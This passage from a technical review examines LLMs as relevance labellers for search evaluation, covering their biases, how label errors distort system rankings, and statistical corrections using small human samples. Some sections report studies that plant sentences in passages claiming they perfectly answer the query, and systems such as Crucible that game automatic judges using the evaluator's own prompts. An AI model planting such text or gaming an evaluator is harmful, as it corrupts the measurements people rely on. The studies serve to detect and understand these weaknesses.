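The explanation prompt comes closest to testing whether requiring a supporting quotation would reduce overrating. With it, four of the five models marked fewer passages as relevant, and their "relevant" labels became more accurate. However, by the same kind of calculation, the share of relevant passages that GPT-4 missed rose from about 11% to 37%. The prompt also told the models that they were expert judges and should use their own knowledge, so asking for an explanation may not have caused these changes. Models can also explain a label without quoting the passage. Kim and colleagues told three small models to identify evidence before judging factual claims,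 and two of them showed a similar shift, towards "not enough information". Requiring a quotation could plausibly reduce the overrating of passages, but this is untested.

### Query words

In that nine-model study, the researchers read passages that the models had wrongly accepted and found that many contained the query's words but nothing useful to the searcher. With the basic prompt, the passages GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected.

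*On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, found that this difference was statistically significant for all nine models. For five of them, the relevant passages the model missed also contained significantly fewer query words than those it accepted. This is only a correlation. Passages on the right topic tend to contain the query's words, and they are also harder to reject for other reasons.

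One experiment tested whether models label irrelevant text as relevant when it contains the query's words. For each of 53 queries, the researchers drew 100 random words from a collection of American English and inserted the query somewhere in the middle. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages a label of 3. It made fewer such errors with the other prompts, and when the query's words were scattered through the text. GPT-4o mostly avoided this mistake.

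The researchers also inserted queries into real passages that both people and the model had graded 0. The models overrated these passages more often than the nonsense text, although GPT-4 mostly raised their grades only to 1.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* separated the words from the meaning. Its researchers took passages that people and the model had both graded 0 and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of these:

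- **An answer without the query's words**, to the effect that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger all their lives.
- **The query's words without an answer**, in a sentence presenting "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together.
- **The query itself.**

When the sentence gave an answer, most models graded the passage 1 or 2 and rarely 3. Only the 1s are clearly too low, since UMBRELA's definition gives a 2 to an answer buried in other text. The study's interpretation, that the models fail to recognise relevance without matching words, is therefore too harsh. The other two sentences should have left the grade at 0. When the sentence contained only the query's words, Gemma gave grades about as high as it had for a real answer, while Qwen mostly gave 0. When it contained the full query, Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust.

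Saha and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found only a weak correlation between word matching and Llama-3.1-8B's tendency to accept irrelevant Wikipedia articles. But their articles came from the top 100 results of a combined ranking, so most probably matched the query's words fairly well, leaving too little variation in word matching to explain much. It is also possible that inserted queries easily mislead a labeller while word matching causes few of its everyday errors.

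A labeller with a good κ can still make errors on passages with inserted query words. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt in the nine-model study, the correlation between κ and the size of these errors was −0.68. Labellers that agreed better with people usually made smaller errors, but the basic prompt did well on κ and badly on the insertion tests. Anyone choosing a labeller could easily run the same check by adding queries to passages that people have already judged irrelevant.

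No published experiment appears to have tested whether requiring a quotation stops labellers from being misled by query words in a passage. It might well help, because a query inserted into a passage is a question and gives the labeller no answer to quote. The labeller could still quote the query itself, but a program could catch that by rejecting any quotation that contains only the query's words.

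### Passage length

To test the effect of length, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a shorter and a longer version of each passage, along with versions in the active and passive voice. Gemini then checked that the meaning was unchanged. The two voices had nearly the same effect on the labels. Shorter versions got lower labels from all four models. Longer versions raised the labels of passages that the model had graded low, and sometimes lowered the labels of passages it had graded high.

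The result for longer versions may be partly an artefact. The study selected up to 20 passages per query for each label that the model had given. A label of 0 can only rise and a label of 3 can only fall, so any rewriting that changed labels at random would produce the same pattern. The drop for shorter versions is harder to dismiss because it was consistent across models. Still, a summary can leave out the detail that answered the query, and the same model wrote and checked the summaries. Having people relabel the short versions would show whether the lower labels were correct.

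Length made less difference in the test with nonsense passages. When the researchers lengthened the passages from 100 words to 200 and 400, still inserting the query once, only GPT-4 changed consistently, making more errors on longer passages.

Quoting evidence first is also untested as a remedy for the effect of passage length. It might reduce the effect by basing the verdict on the sentence that answers the query, which is the same length in a short passage or a long one. But a longer passage also has more sentences that a labeller could mistake for evidence.

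### Text planted to influence the labeller

Website owners have long stuffed pages with popular search terms to rank higher. If language models label pages for relevance, owners could also plant text aimed at the models. The nine-model study tested a simple version of this by starting irrelevant passages with a sentence claiming that the passage answered the query perfectly.

This worked less well than inserting the query. All the larger models except Command-R+ gave every nonsense passage a 0 despite the claim, and they made fairly few errors on real irrelevant passages. Claude 3 Haiku's result on the nonsense passages is hard to interpret because about half of its replies were unreadable. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the test used one fixed, rather crude sentence, so it is weak evidence about more carefully written text.

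None of these studies tested whether asking for a quotation protects a labeller from claims planted in a passage, and it isn't clear that it would. The labeller could easily quote the planted claim, and a string search would confirm that it appears in the passage. The quotation would mainly help a person reviewing the label, who could see that the "evidence" is only a sentence praising the passage.

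### Models that are too strict

Some labellers are too strict, and the same model can be too lenient or slightly too strict depending on the prompt. GPT-4 marked 53% of the 2021 and 2022 passages as relevant with the basic prompt, 57% with a version of the Bing prompt, and 31% with the explanation prompt. People marked 33% as relevant.

Errors also vary by model. Llama-3.1-8B accepted more than half of the irrelevant Wikipedia articles, while GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini rejected about 40% of the relevant ones from 2009. When labelling images, o3 missed about a third of the COCO pairs that the expert accepted.

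The collection probably matters because human assessors used different standards of relevance. A Wikipedia article counted as relevant if the assessors had highlighted any of it, even one sentence in a very long one. In the Deep Learning collections, a passage usually has to contain an answer. A model with a standard between these two would look strict on the Wikipedia articles and lenient on the Deep Learning passages. No study has tested this explanation by giving one model the same passages under both human standards.

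A model can also appear strict because the human grades are wrong. In the 2019 collection, Upadhyay and colleagues noticed many passages that people had graded 3 and GPT-4o had graded 0. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, the assessor had given a 3 to a passage describing the colours and stripes of the Thai flag. Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o, but they checked only some of these cases by hand.

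Requiring a quotation could make a labeller stricter when the evidence is spread over several sentences. It could also make the labeller more lenient. GPT-4.1 mini highlighted text in many of the Wikipedia articles that it had rejected when asked for only a label, although the highlighting prompt assumed there was something to find. No published study appears to have tested whether requiring quotations makes an overly strict labeller less strict.

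### Model-written passages

The best evidence on relevance labels is against the idea that models give higher grades to text that resembles their own writing. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a 2025 study by researchers at Google, models rewrote passages, and labellers graded both the original and rewritten versions. Alaofi and colleagues summarise the result as similar distributions for the two sets of grades. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* cites the same work as finding no general bias, even when the writer and labeller came from the same model family.

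The test is limited because it assumes that rewriting doesn't change a passage's relevance, although human assessors in earlier work had supported this assumption. Label distributions can also stay similar when individual labels change, if the changes cancel out. And a rewritten passage keeps the facts and structure of its human original, so the result may not hold for passages that a model writes from scratch.

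The case that model labellers prefer model-written text is mostly indirect. Alaofi and colleagues point out that models now also write and expand search queries. A labeller might then overrate a model-written passage because its wording fits a model-written query, which would be another form of the query-word effect, but they did not test this. A labeller that marks down short passages will also seem to prefer model-written text whenever that text is longer. A fair test would use model-written and human-written passages of matched length and have people grade both.

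Labellers may also favour search systems built on their own model, but that is a separate bias, which concerns the passages a system selects, not who wrote them. No one has tested whether asking for a quotation reduces labellers' preference for model-written text. There is less reason to expect it to work here than when labellers are misled by query words, because the quoted sentence has the same style as the passage it comes from.

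## What label errors do to comparisons of search systems

Labels affect a comparison of search systems only through the scores calculated from them. Whether label errors rank the wrong system first therefore depends on both how many labels are wrong and which systems returned the mislabelled passages.

### From labels to scores

The usual score for a run is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It adds up the grades of the passages that the system returned, giving less weight to those further down the list, and divides the total by what the best possible ranking would have earned:

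DCG = grade₁ / log₂(2) + grade₂ / log₂(3) + grade₃ / log₂(4) + …

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible ranking

In this simple version, the first passage's grade counts in full, the second's for 63%, the third's for 50% and the fourth's for 43%. nDCG@20 covers the first 20 passages. Another common score, Recall@100, is the share of the pool's relevant passages that appear in a run's first 100 results, in any order. The score for a whole run is the average over all queries.

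Suppose systems A and B each return four passages for a query, with no passage in common. Two labellers each grade four of the eight passages one step too high. One raises the second and third passages from each system, while the other raises all four of B's.

| Grades from | A's passages | B's passages | nDCG, A | nDCG, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
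| Labeller with even errors | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 0 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Labeller with one-sided errors | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Half the labels are wrong in both cases. The even errors add the same amount to both systems' DCG, so A stays ahead, while the one-sided errors rank B first. Label agreement doesn't reveal this difference between the labellers. Both match the human labels on four passages and have a κ of 0.35, and each grade appears as often in one set of labels as in the other.

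Averaging over queries reduces the effect of label errors that favour search system A on some queries and system B on others, but it does not reduce a bias towards B on every query. The same is true when the labels come from human assessors.

### Rankings of whole runs at TREC

The largest test of this kind took place at TREC's 2024 RAG track. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared 77 runs from 19 teams. NIST's assessors labelled the pooled passages for 27 queries without help from a model, and UMBRELA, using GPT-4o, labelled the same pools. The organisers had taken the queries from Bing's logs only weeks before the deadline, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have been trained on human labels for them.

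| Score | τ, whole runs | τ, average over single queries |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

A τ of 0.890 means that the two sets of labels put about 160 of the 2,926 pairs of runs in opposite orders. The rankings agreed this well even though UMBRELA was much more lenient than the assessors, grading 68% of passages above 0 compared with their 48%. Most of this leniency evidently benefited all the systems about equally.

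On a single query, more than a fifth of the pairs came out in opposite orders by nDCG@20. Averaging over queries removes much of this disagreement. The τ for whole runs averaged 0.77 with random sets of nine queries and 0.81 with 18, and was 0.89 with all 27.

The 2025 track used harder requests and replaced GPT-4o with a panel of five models. Upadhyay and colleagues list the scores of 46 runs on 22 requests under both the panel's labels and the assessors'. The listed nDCG@30 scores give a τ of about 0.92 between the two rankings. All but one run scored slightly lower with the panel's labels, and this kind of shared error again leaves a ranking intact. Agreement was weaker on single requests, and it improved when the score covered the first 100 passages instead of the first 30.

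Relevance labels can also affect later stages of an evaluation. In the 2025 track, models extracted key facts from the passages labelled relevant, and answers earned credit for containing those facts. The resulting scores agreed better with those from the most manual process when humans labelled the passages than when models did every step.

### The best systems

Researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, but τ over all runs can be high even when human and model labels rank the best systems differently. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the 2024 results and found that τ fell from 0.89 for all runs to 0.51 for the 20 ranked highest with human labels. The run ranked first with UMBRELA's labels came fifth with human labels, and the run ranked first with human labels came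 sixth with UMBRELA's.

The overall figure hides this because few of the pairs compare two of the best systems. Clarke and Dietz count 75 systems, which form 2,775 pairs, and only 190 of these are between two systems in the top 20. A labeller that put the top 20 in random order but got every other pair right would still have an overall τ of about 0.93. Sanderson pointed out that many of the other pairs are easy to order because the two systems' scores are far apart.

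The 2025 scores show a similar decline, from about 0.92 for all runs to 0.81 for the top 20 and 0.51 for the top 10. But these low values can make the labels look worse than they are. The top ten runs were the same with both sets of labels, and the same two came first and second. Of the 45 pairs of runs within the top ten, 11 were in opposite orders, and in each of those pairs the scores from human labels differed by less than 0.02. Four of the runs scored within 0.003 of each other.

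A second human assessor might well have reversed many of these pairs too. When Parry and colleagues had new people relabel the 2019 collection, several of the strongest systems moved a good deal in the ranking. Neither TREC comparison included a second set of human labels for the same queries, as Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge for 2024, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.51. Clarke and Dietz also accept that chance could explain some of the differences, given only 27 queries. Still, a researcher can't use these model labels to show that a new system beats the best one by 0.01, and one assessor's labels for 22 requests may not be enough either.

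### Significance tests

Researchers usually run a significance test before announcing an improvement, to check whether the difference between two systems is consistent enough across queries that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, examined whether these tests give the same results with model labels as with human labels. They used the Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2023. People had labelled 43 to 82 queries per year, and GPT-4 had labelled another 146 to 618.

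Otero and colleagues treated the human result as correct for every pair of runs. The table gives the range over the five years for tests on nDCG. For the last column, they randomly sampled the queries GPT-4 had labelled to match the number that people had labelled.

| | All of GPT-4's queries | Equal number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Significant with human labels, and also with GPT-4's | 92–98% | 83–94% |
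| Not significant with human labels, but significant with GPT-4's | 54–94% | 36–67% |

When the human labels showed a significant difference between two systems, GPT-4's labels rarely failed to show it. But they also showed a significant difference for many, often most, of the pairs where the human labels showed none. The results were somewhat worse with average precision, another common score. On that score, with equal numbers of queries, GPT-4's labels showed a significant difference for 38% to 72% of the pairs where the human labels showed none.

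Otero and colleagues call these cases false positives, but some of them may be real differences. A test on 43 queries can easily miss a small difference that a test on 157 queries detects, which probably explains why the rate fell when the numbers were equal. Even with equal numbers, the two sets contained different queries. If a test has a 50% chance of detecting some real difference, two tests on separate human-labelled sets would also disagree about it half the time. Otero and colleagues did not compare two human-labelled sets, so it isn't clear how much of the 36% to 67% is due to the model.

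We should still expect some false positives, because a significance test accounts for variation between queries but treats the labels as correct. If a labeller gives one system a small undeserved advantage on nearly every query, the test will treat this as a consistent difference between the systems, and adding more queries will make the difference look more certain.

The same study also shows how far a single run can move between the human and GPT-4 rankings. With nDCG, τ was between 0.80 and 0.90 in all five years, but some runs moved five or more places every year, and the largest moves across both scores exceeded 40 places. Measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking were mostly lower than τ, but one of them, rank-biased overlap, was 0.93 for 2019 and 0.97 for 2021 with nDCG. The two rankings came from different queries here too, which may account for some of the movement.

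### Search systems that use the labeller

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) starts from the observation that searching and labelling are the same problem, because both involve predicting which passages are relevant. Anyone can therefore make a labeller part of a search system by having it grade the first 100 results and then sorting them by grade. If the same labeller later evaluates that system, the system earns a high score for agreeing with the labeller, even where the labeller is wrong, a problem researchers call circularity.

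Clarke and Dietz tested this at TREC 2024 with a run designed to exploit automatic labels. They pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a prompt from earlier work, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. They did this without UMBRELA's labels or prompt. The run ranked 5th when scored with UMBRELA's labels and 28th when scored with human ones.

Another of their runs used a labelling prompt to rerank the organisers' baseline results. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd place with UMBRELA's labels, and from 9th to 4th with human labels. Reranking with a language model can therefore really improve results, so honest teams have a reason to do it. However, UMBRELA's labels put both runs near the top, while human labels put only this one there.

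Clarke and Dietz tested what would happen if everyone did this. They reranked all the submitted runs with UMBRELA's labels, then scored the new runs once with those labels and once with human ones. The table gives τ between the two resulting system rankings, for the systems that scored best on the human labels.

| Systems included | Original runs | All runs reranked with UMBRELA's labels |
|---|---|---|
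| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Twelve of the reranked systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which suggests nearly perfect search. With human labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

This simulation is an extreme case, because the systems had access to the exact labels later used to score them. Reranking everything with the same labels also made the systems more alike, as the narrow range of human scores suggests, and that alone lowers τ. The τ of −0.40 comes from only ten pairs of systems, seven of which were in the wrong order. Among the top 20, where agreement was already poor, reranking made little difference. The inflated scores are stronger evidence of circularity than the fall in τ.

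Less direct forms of circularity are harder to avoid. A team may train its search system on labels from a popular model, or build it on the same model as the labeller, without intending to game the evaluation. Clarke and Dietz cite *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, which found that model labellers are clearly biased towards search systems that rank passages with language models. They predict that the agreement between model and human rankings will weaken as more systems adopt language-model rankers.

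### Systems better than the labeller

Soboroff's other objection applies even when no system copies the labeller. A ranking that follows the labels exactly gets the highest possible score, so a system whose ranking is more accurate than the labels loses points where the two differ.

Suppose that two passages in a pool answer the query about when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened. One uses the word "opened", and the other has the sentence "Cars first crossed the bridge on 1 July 1940". The labeller accepts only the passage with "opened". System X returns both passages, with the paraphrase first. System Y returns the "opened" passage, followed by an irrelevant one. With yes/no labels, their nDCG scores for the top two results are:

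| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| The labeller's labels | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Soboroff concludes that a new model will look worse than the older one that wrote the labels, because the new model's improvements will come from passages that the older one rejected or never labelled. He accepts that human labels limit measured performance in the same way, but considers this less of a problem because search systems are meant to match human judgment.

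When systems are scored against a labeller's judgments, none can outscore the labeller's own ranking, but a better system can still outscore a worse one. For example, a labeller might give correct yes/no labels to 80% of passages and make mistakes that are independent of the search systems' mistakes. A system that is right about 95% of passages would then agree with the labeller on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of them, while a system that is right about 70% would agree on 62%. But a system that copies the labeller would agree on 100%, even though it is right about only 80%. The ceiling therefore distorts comparisons most when some systems share the labeller's mistakes and others don't.

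In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues replaced TREC's labels with a random selection of documents from the pools, and the best systems looked like the worst. Javed Aslam and Robert Savell later explained why. In the TREC-8 pools, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. The random labels mainly rewarded systems for returning the same documents as other systems, so the best systems lost points for finding documents that the others had missed. A modern labeller is far better than a random draw, so this extreme case shows how the failure could arise but doesn't show how common it is now.

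A labeller can avoid the ceiling if it has better information about relevance than the systems it evaluates. Soboroff gives the example of a model trained on human labels for the same queries, which the search systems don't have. A larger or more expensive model might also have an advantage, but the advantage won't last if the model soon becomes cheap enough to use in search systems. Clarke and Dietz's runs suggest that cost already does little to prevent this, because a reranker needs to grade only the passages near the top of the ranking.

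### Knowing the evaluation's secrets

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system gains when its developers know how the evaluation works. The systems wrote long reports with citations, so the results don't transfer directly to passage labels. The test used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC track. For each request, people had written 10 to 20 questions with answers, called nuggets, that a good report should cover. A language model checked which nuggets each report covered and whether its citations supported its sentences.

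Dietz and colleagues built a report-writing system called Crucible and gave it two kinds of inside information:

- **The evaluator's prompts.** Crucible ran the evaluator's own checks on its draft sentences and deleted any that failed. This raised its score for citation support by about a fifth.
- **The nuggets.** Crucible wrote its report around the official questions and answers, which raised the share of nuggets it covered by roughly half.

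With both the organisers' prompts and the nuggets, Crucible came close to a perfect score on every measure. Organisers often publish their prompts, but a system would normally have to guess the nuggets. Crucible guessed some of them correctly without help, and guessing should be easier when a language model has drafted the official nugget list.

Dietz and colleagues don't regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements, but they had no full set of human judgments to test this. They read two reports that Crucible produced for the same request, one with the inside information and one without, and disagreed about which had more relevant facts. One of them found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy, so some of the gain may be real.

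In one track at TREC 2025, a model using the same kind of check as Crucible's filter gave all the filtered versions of Crucible almost the same, nearly perfect score for citation support. In another track, where people judged the citations, the scores of Crucible's variants differed widely. This also hints that the filter was better at selecting text that passes a model's check than text that passes a person's, but the tracks had different tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled.

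### The case for automatic labels

Defenders of automatic labels mostly make a narrower claim than the one their critics attack. In the 2024 study, Upadhyay and colleagues, including Soboroff himself, concluded that UMBRELA can replace human labels for measuring the effectiveness of whole runs in evaluations like TREC's. They didn't claim that it reliably picks the better of two leading systems.

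They also found no clear benefit from having people and models work together. In one arrangement, UMBRELA removed the passages it had graded 0 before assessors labelled the rest, which cut the pools by about 40%. In another, assessors also saw UMBRELA's grades and could change them. Neither produced rankings noticeably closer to the unaided assessors' rankings than UMBRELA produced alone. The test was weak because each arrangement covered different queries, which can change a ranking even when the labels are perfect.

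The 2025 overview repeats the main conclusion, calling the panel's labels a "reliable run-level surrogate" for human labels. No published work, including the overview, appears to answer Clarke and Dietz's circularity argument directly. The high τ does not refute it, because it covers only the systems that teams submitted that year, and few of the 2024 systems are known to have used a labeller for reranking.

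A more practical defence of model labels is that many people have no human labels to use instead. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) list circularity among the main threats to automatic evaluation in *Auto-Judge*, but observe that a weak, cheap signal is often preferable to none. Soboroff accepts that model labels may be useful as noisy training data. A team deciding which of 50 rough prototypes to drop can tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable in a published claim to have beaten the best system.

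Farzi and colleagues also set up a way to keep testing labellers on new systems. Labellers grade the latest TREC submissions before the human labels exist, and the organisers delay publishing those labels so that models can't learn them. *TREC Auto-Judge*, by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, describes the plan, which includes tests for circularity and measures of agreement on the best systems. For the pilot, which was due to run until the end of January 2026, the TREC Auto-Judge site still listed ordinary τ as the main measure, alongside others.

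## Using a small set of human labels to check and correct the model

A model whose labels ranked last year's search systems well may still rank this year's incorrectly. To check, people can label a small random sample of the passages the model labelled. This calibration sample shows how often the model errs and in which direction, and a simple formula can use that information to correct any total or score based on the model's labels.

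### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Decide what to estimate and list everything it covers. This could be the share of relevant passages in a pool, or one system's average score over a set of queries.
2. Draw a random sample from that list. A sample of disputed or interesting passages would give the wrong error rates.
3. Have people label the sample under the same grade definitions as the model, without seeing its verdicts.
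4. Build an error table that counts each combination of human and model label.
5. Correct the estimate and report an interval around it.

A team should finalize the prompt before drawing the sample. If it tries ten prompts on the same passages and keeps the best, the error table will make that prompt look better than it is.

### A worked example

Suppose the model marks 4,200 of a pool's 10,000 passages (42%) as relevant, and we want to estimate what share people would mark as relevant. People label a random sample of 100, with the same results as in the earlier table on agreement: 25 passages are marked relevant by both people and the model, 5 by people only, 15 by the model only, and 55 by neither.

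One method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening. It uses the model's sensitivity, which is another name for its recall (25/30 = 83.3%), and its specificity, the share of irrelevant passages that it rejects (55/70 = 78.6%). The 42% that the model accepts must be a mixture of correct and wrong acceptances:

0.42 = share × 0.833 + (1 − share) × 0.214

Solving for the share gives the general formula:

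share = (model's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

share = (0.42 + 0.786 − 1) / (0.833 + 0.786 − 1) ≈ 33%

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample to the model's total:

share = model's share in the pool + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

share = 0.42 + (0.30 − 0.40) = 32%

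The width of the interval depends on how much those differences vary. The difference is +1 for 5 passages, −1 for 15 and 0 for 80, so the variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±8.5 points. The 42% adds no uncertainty because it is calculated from the whole pool.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels a weight, w:

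share = human share in the sample + w × (model's share in the pool − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight is the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels:

w = (0.25 − 0.30 × 0.40) / (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.54

share = 0.30 + 0.54 × (0.42 − 0.40) ≈ 31%

With yes/no labels, a more intuitive calculation gives the same answer. People accepted 25 of the 40 sampled passages that the model accepted, and 5 of the 60 that it rejected. Applying those rates to the pool gives 4,200 × 25/40 + 5,800 × 5/60 = 3,108 relevant passages.

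| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 42% | – |
| Error-rate correction (Rogan–Gladen) | 33% | ±13 points |
| PPI | 32% | ±8.5 points |
| PPI with the best weight | 31% | ±7.3 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | 30% | ±9.0 points |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula used here for the Rogan–Gladen interval. This interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, so here the correction is worse than ignoring the model. The method uses the sample only to estimate the model's error rates, and does not use the direct evidence that 30 of 100 random passages were relevant. It then divides by 0.62, which magnifies any mistake in those rates. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI always has a smaller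 variance than Rogan–Gladen in large random samples, and that no standard method for yes/no labels beats PPI with the best weight.

The gain from the model depends on r, the correlation between its labels and people's:

equivalent number of human labels = actual number / (1 − r²)

In the example, the correlation r is 0.58, so 100 human labels plus the model's labels are equivalent to about 150 human labels alone. If r were 0.3, the model would add the equivalent of 10 human labels for every 100, and if r were 0.9, it would add more than 400. When people and the model accept similar shares of passages, r is close to κ, which is 0.57 here. Having the model label more passages would not help, because it has already labelled the whole pool.

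A model with a respectable κ therefore saves less human work than you might expect from its speed. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 900 human-labelled passages without the model and 600 with it.

All of these methods estimate how the people who labelled the sample would have labelled the whole pool. If those people are too strict or misread the query, the corrected estimate will be wrong in the same way. With assessors like those who labelled the 2021 podcast segments, the correction would move good model labels towards the assessors' mistakes.

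### Sampling by query, and finding rare labels

The interval above also assumes that each passage is independent evidence. Passages for one query are not, because a model that misreads a query will probably mislabel many of its passages. Suppose the 100 passages come from 10 queries, ten from each, and that errors on the same query have a correlation of 0.2. Survey statisticians call the resulting loss the design effect:

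design effect = 1 + (passages per query − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 100 passages then provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones, so an interval of plus or minus 7.3 points should be about plus or minus 12. Labelling one passage from each of 100 queries would avoid this, but it takes longer because the assessor has to learn about a new query each time.

Scores such as nDCG are calculated for a whole query, so the sample has to consist of queries, with every passage that affects the score labelled. A common way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which redraws the sampled queries at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, recalculates the estimate each time and reports the range of the middle 95% of the estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends redrawing whichever unit the evaluation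 sampled. For search, that means queries rather than single passages.

Simple random samples work badly when relevant passages are rare. If the model accepts only 500 of 10,000 passages, a random 100 will include about five of them, far too few to measure how often its "relevant" labels are right. The fix is to oversample the accepted passages and then reweight. For example, people could label 50 of the 500 accepted passages, each of which then stands for 10 passages in the pool, and 50 of the 9,500 rejected ones, each of which stands for 190. Suppose they accept 30 of the first group and 1 of the second:

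relevant passages = 30 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 490, or 4.9% of the pool

Without the weights, the estimate would be 31 out of 100, or 31%.

The larger group of accepted passages shows that about 60% of the model's "relevant" labels are right, give or take 14 points. With only five such passages, the margin would be about 43 points. But the 4.9% is still very uncertain, because a single passage that the model wrongly rejected accounts for 190 of the 490. If the main aim is to estimate how many relevant passages the model misses, it would be better to draw more of the sample from its rejections.

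### Intervals for search scores

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, were the first to apply PPI to search scores. For every query, the model's labels give a predicted score. On the queries that people have also labelled, the average gap between the human-based score and the predicted one gives the correction:

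score = average predicted score, all queries + average (human score − predicted score), labelled queries

They tested this on DCG@10 for BM25, a standard word-matching search method. The labeller was Flan-UL2, an open model with modest capabilities even at the time, and it rated relevance far too highly. On the Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2022, BM25 scored 8.25 with human labels and 12.93 with the model's. On the 2004 TREC collection, it scored 2.71 with human labels and 4.32 with the model's.

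Oosterhuis and colleagues also developed a method, based on conformal risk control, that uses the probability the model assigns to each grade. It calculates an optimistic score by shifting probability towards high grades and a pessimistic one by shifting it towards low grades. The human-labelled queries determine how large the shifts must be for the true score to fall between the two about 95% of the time. Unlike PPI, this method also gives an interval for each query, which is wider when the model's predictions are less certain.

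The table shows how many human-labelled queries each method needed for its 95% intervals to contain the true score in at least 95% of 500 repetitions.

| Method | Deep Learning tracks | 2004 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, bootstrap | At least 40 | Not quite reached with 100 |
| PPI | Under 20 | Under 40 |
| Conformal risk control | Under 30 | Under 50 |

The paper summarizes this as 30 queries, which is slightly optimistic for the 2004 collection. Thirty queries can require labels for up to 300 passages, because DCG@10 uses ten results per query.

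PPI's intervals, though reliable, were wider than the bootstrap's on the Deep Learning tracks and about as wide on the 2004 collection. Conformal risk control gave the narrowest intervals on both. PPI's intervals were probably this wide because the version used gave the model's labels full weight, which can produce wider intervals than ignoring them if the labeller is weak. When the researchers corrupted the model's labels, the intervals from PPI and conformal risk control grew wider but still contained the true score at least 95% of the time.

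In the experiment, Oosterhuis and colleagues evaluated one search system at a time. The same formula can compare two systems when applied to the difference between their scores on each query, but they did not test how many labels that takes.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) extended the approach to product search at Amazon, using weighted PPI to estimate precision at 4, the share of the top four results that are relevant. Its derivation sums over every combination of relevant and irrelevant results and assumes that the results are independent. Neither step is necessary for this score, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The model's prediction for a query is therefore the mean of the four results' probabilities of being relevant.

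On a public collection of shopping queries, the standard error with 30 human-labelled queries was 4.45 points. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet for 3,000 more queries reduced it to 3.67, about what 44 human-labelled queries would give alone. The results for 60,000 extra queries conflict. One table in *PRECISE* gives 4.45, which is no improvement, but the text gives 3.50. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, also gives 3.50. These figures come from only 50 repeated samples, so small differences between them mean little. The test also left out products with intermediate grades, which are usually the hardest to label.

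The method's most practical test was deciding whether to launch a system that rewrites customers' queries, many of which mix Hindi and English. Experts labelled results for 100 queries in two hours, and a model labelled results for 8,400 more. The corrected estimates ranked one version of the rewriting prompt first, another second and the existing system last. In a live test with customers, the top-ranked version raised daily sales by 4.07%. According to Divekar, the model's uncorrected labels could not separate the three options because they inflated all the scores by similar amounts.

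The live test supports the decision but does not show that the model's labels were needed to reach it. The 100 human-labelled queries alone favoured the winning version, with 65.7% of its top four results relevant, compared with 61.1% for the existing system.

### Reusing a correction

Measuring a labeller's errors once and applying the correction everywhere would save a lot of work, but how well this works depends on what changes. Suppose the model from the worked example labels a new pool in which 10% of passages are relevant, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It will mark about 28% as relevant. Rogan–Gladen recovers the true 10%, while PPI with the old average difference gives 18%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, although its intervals are wider.

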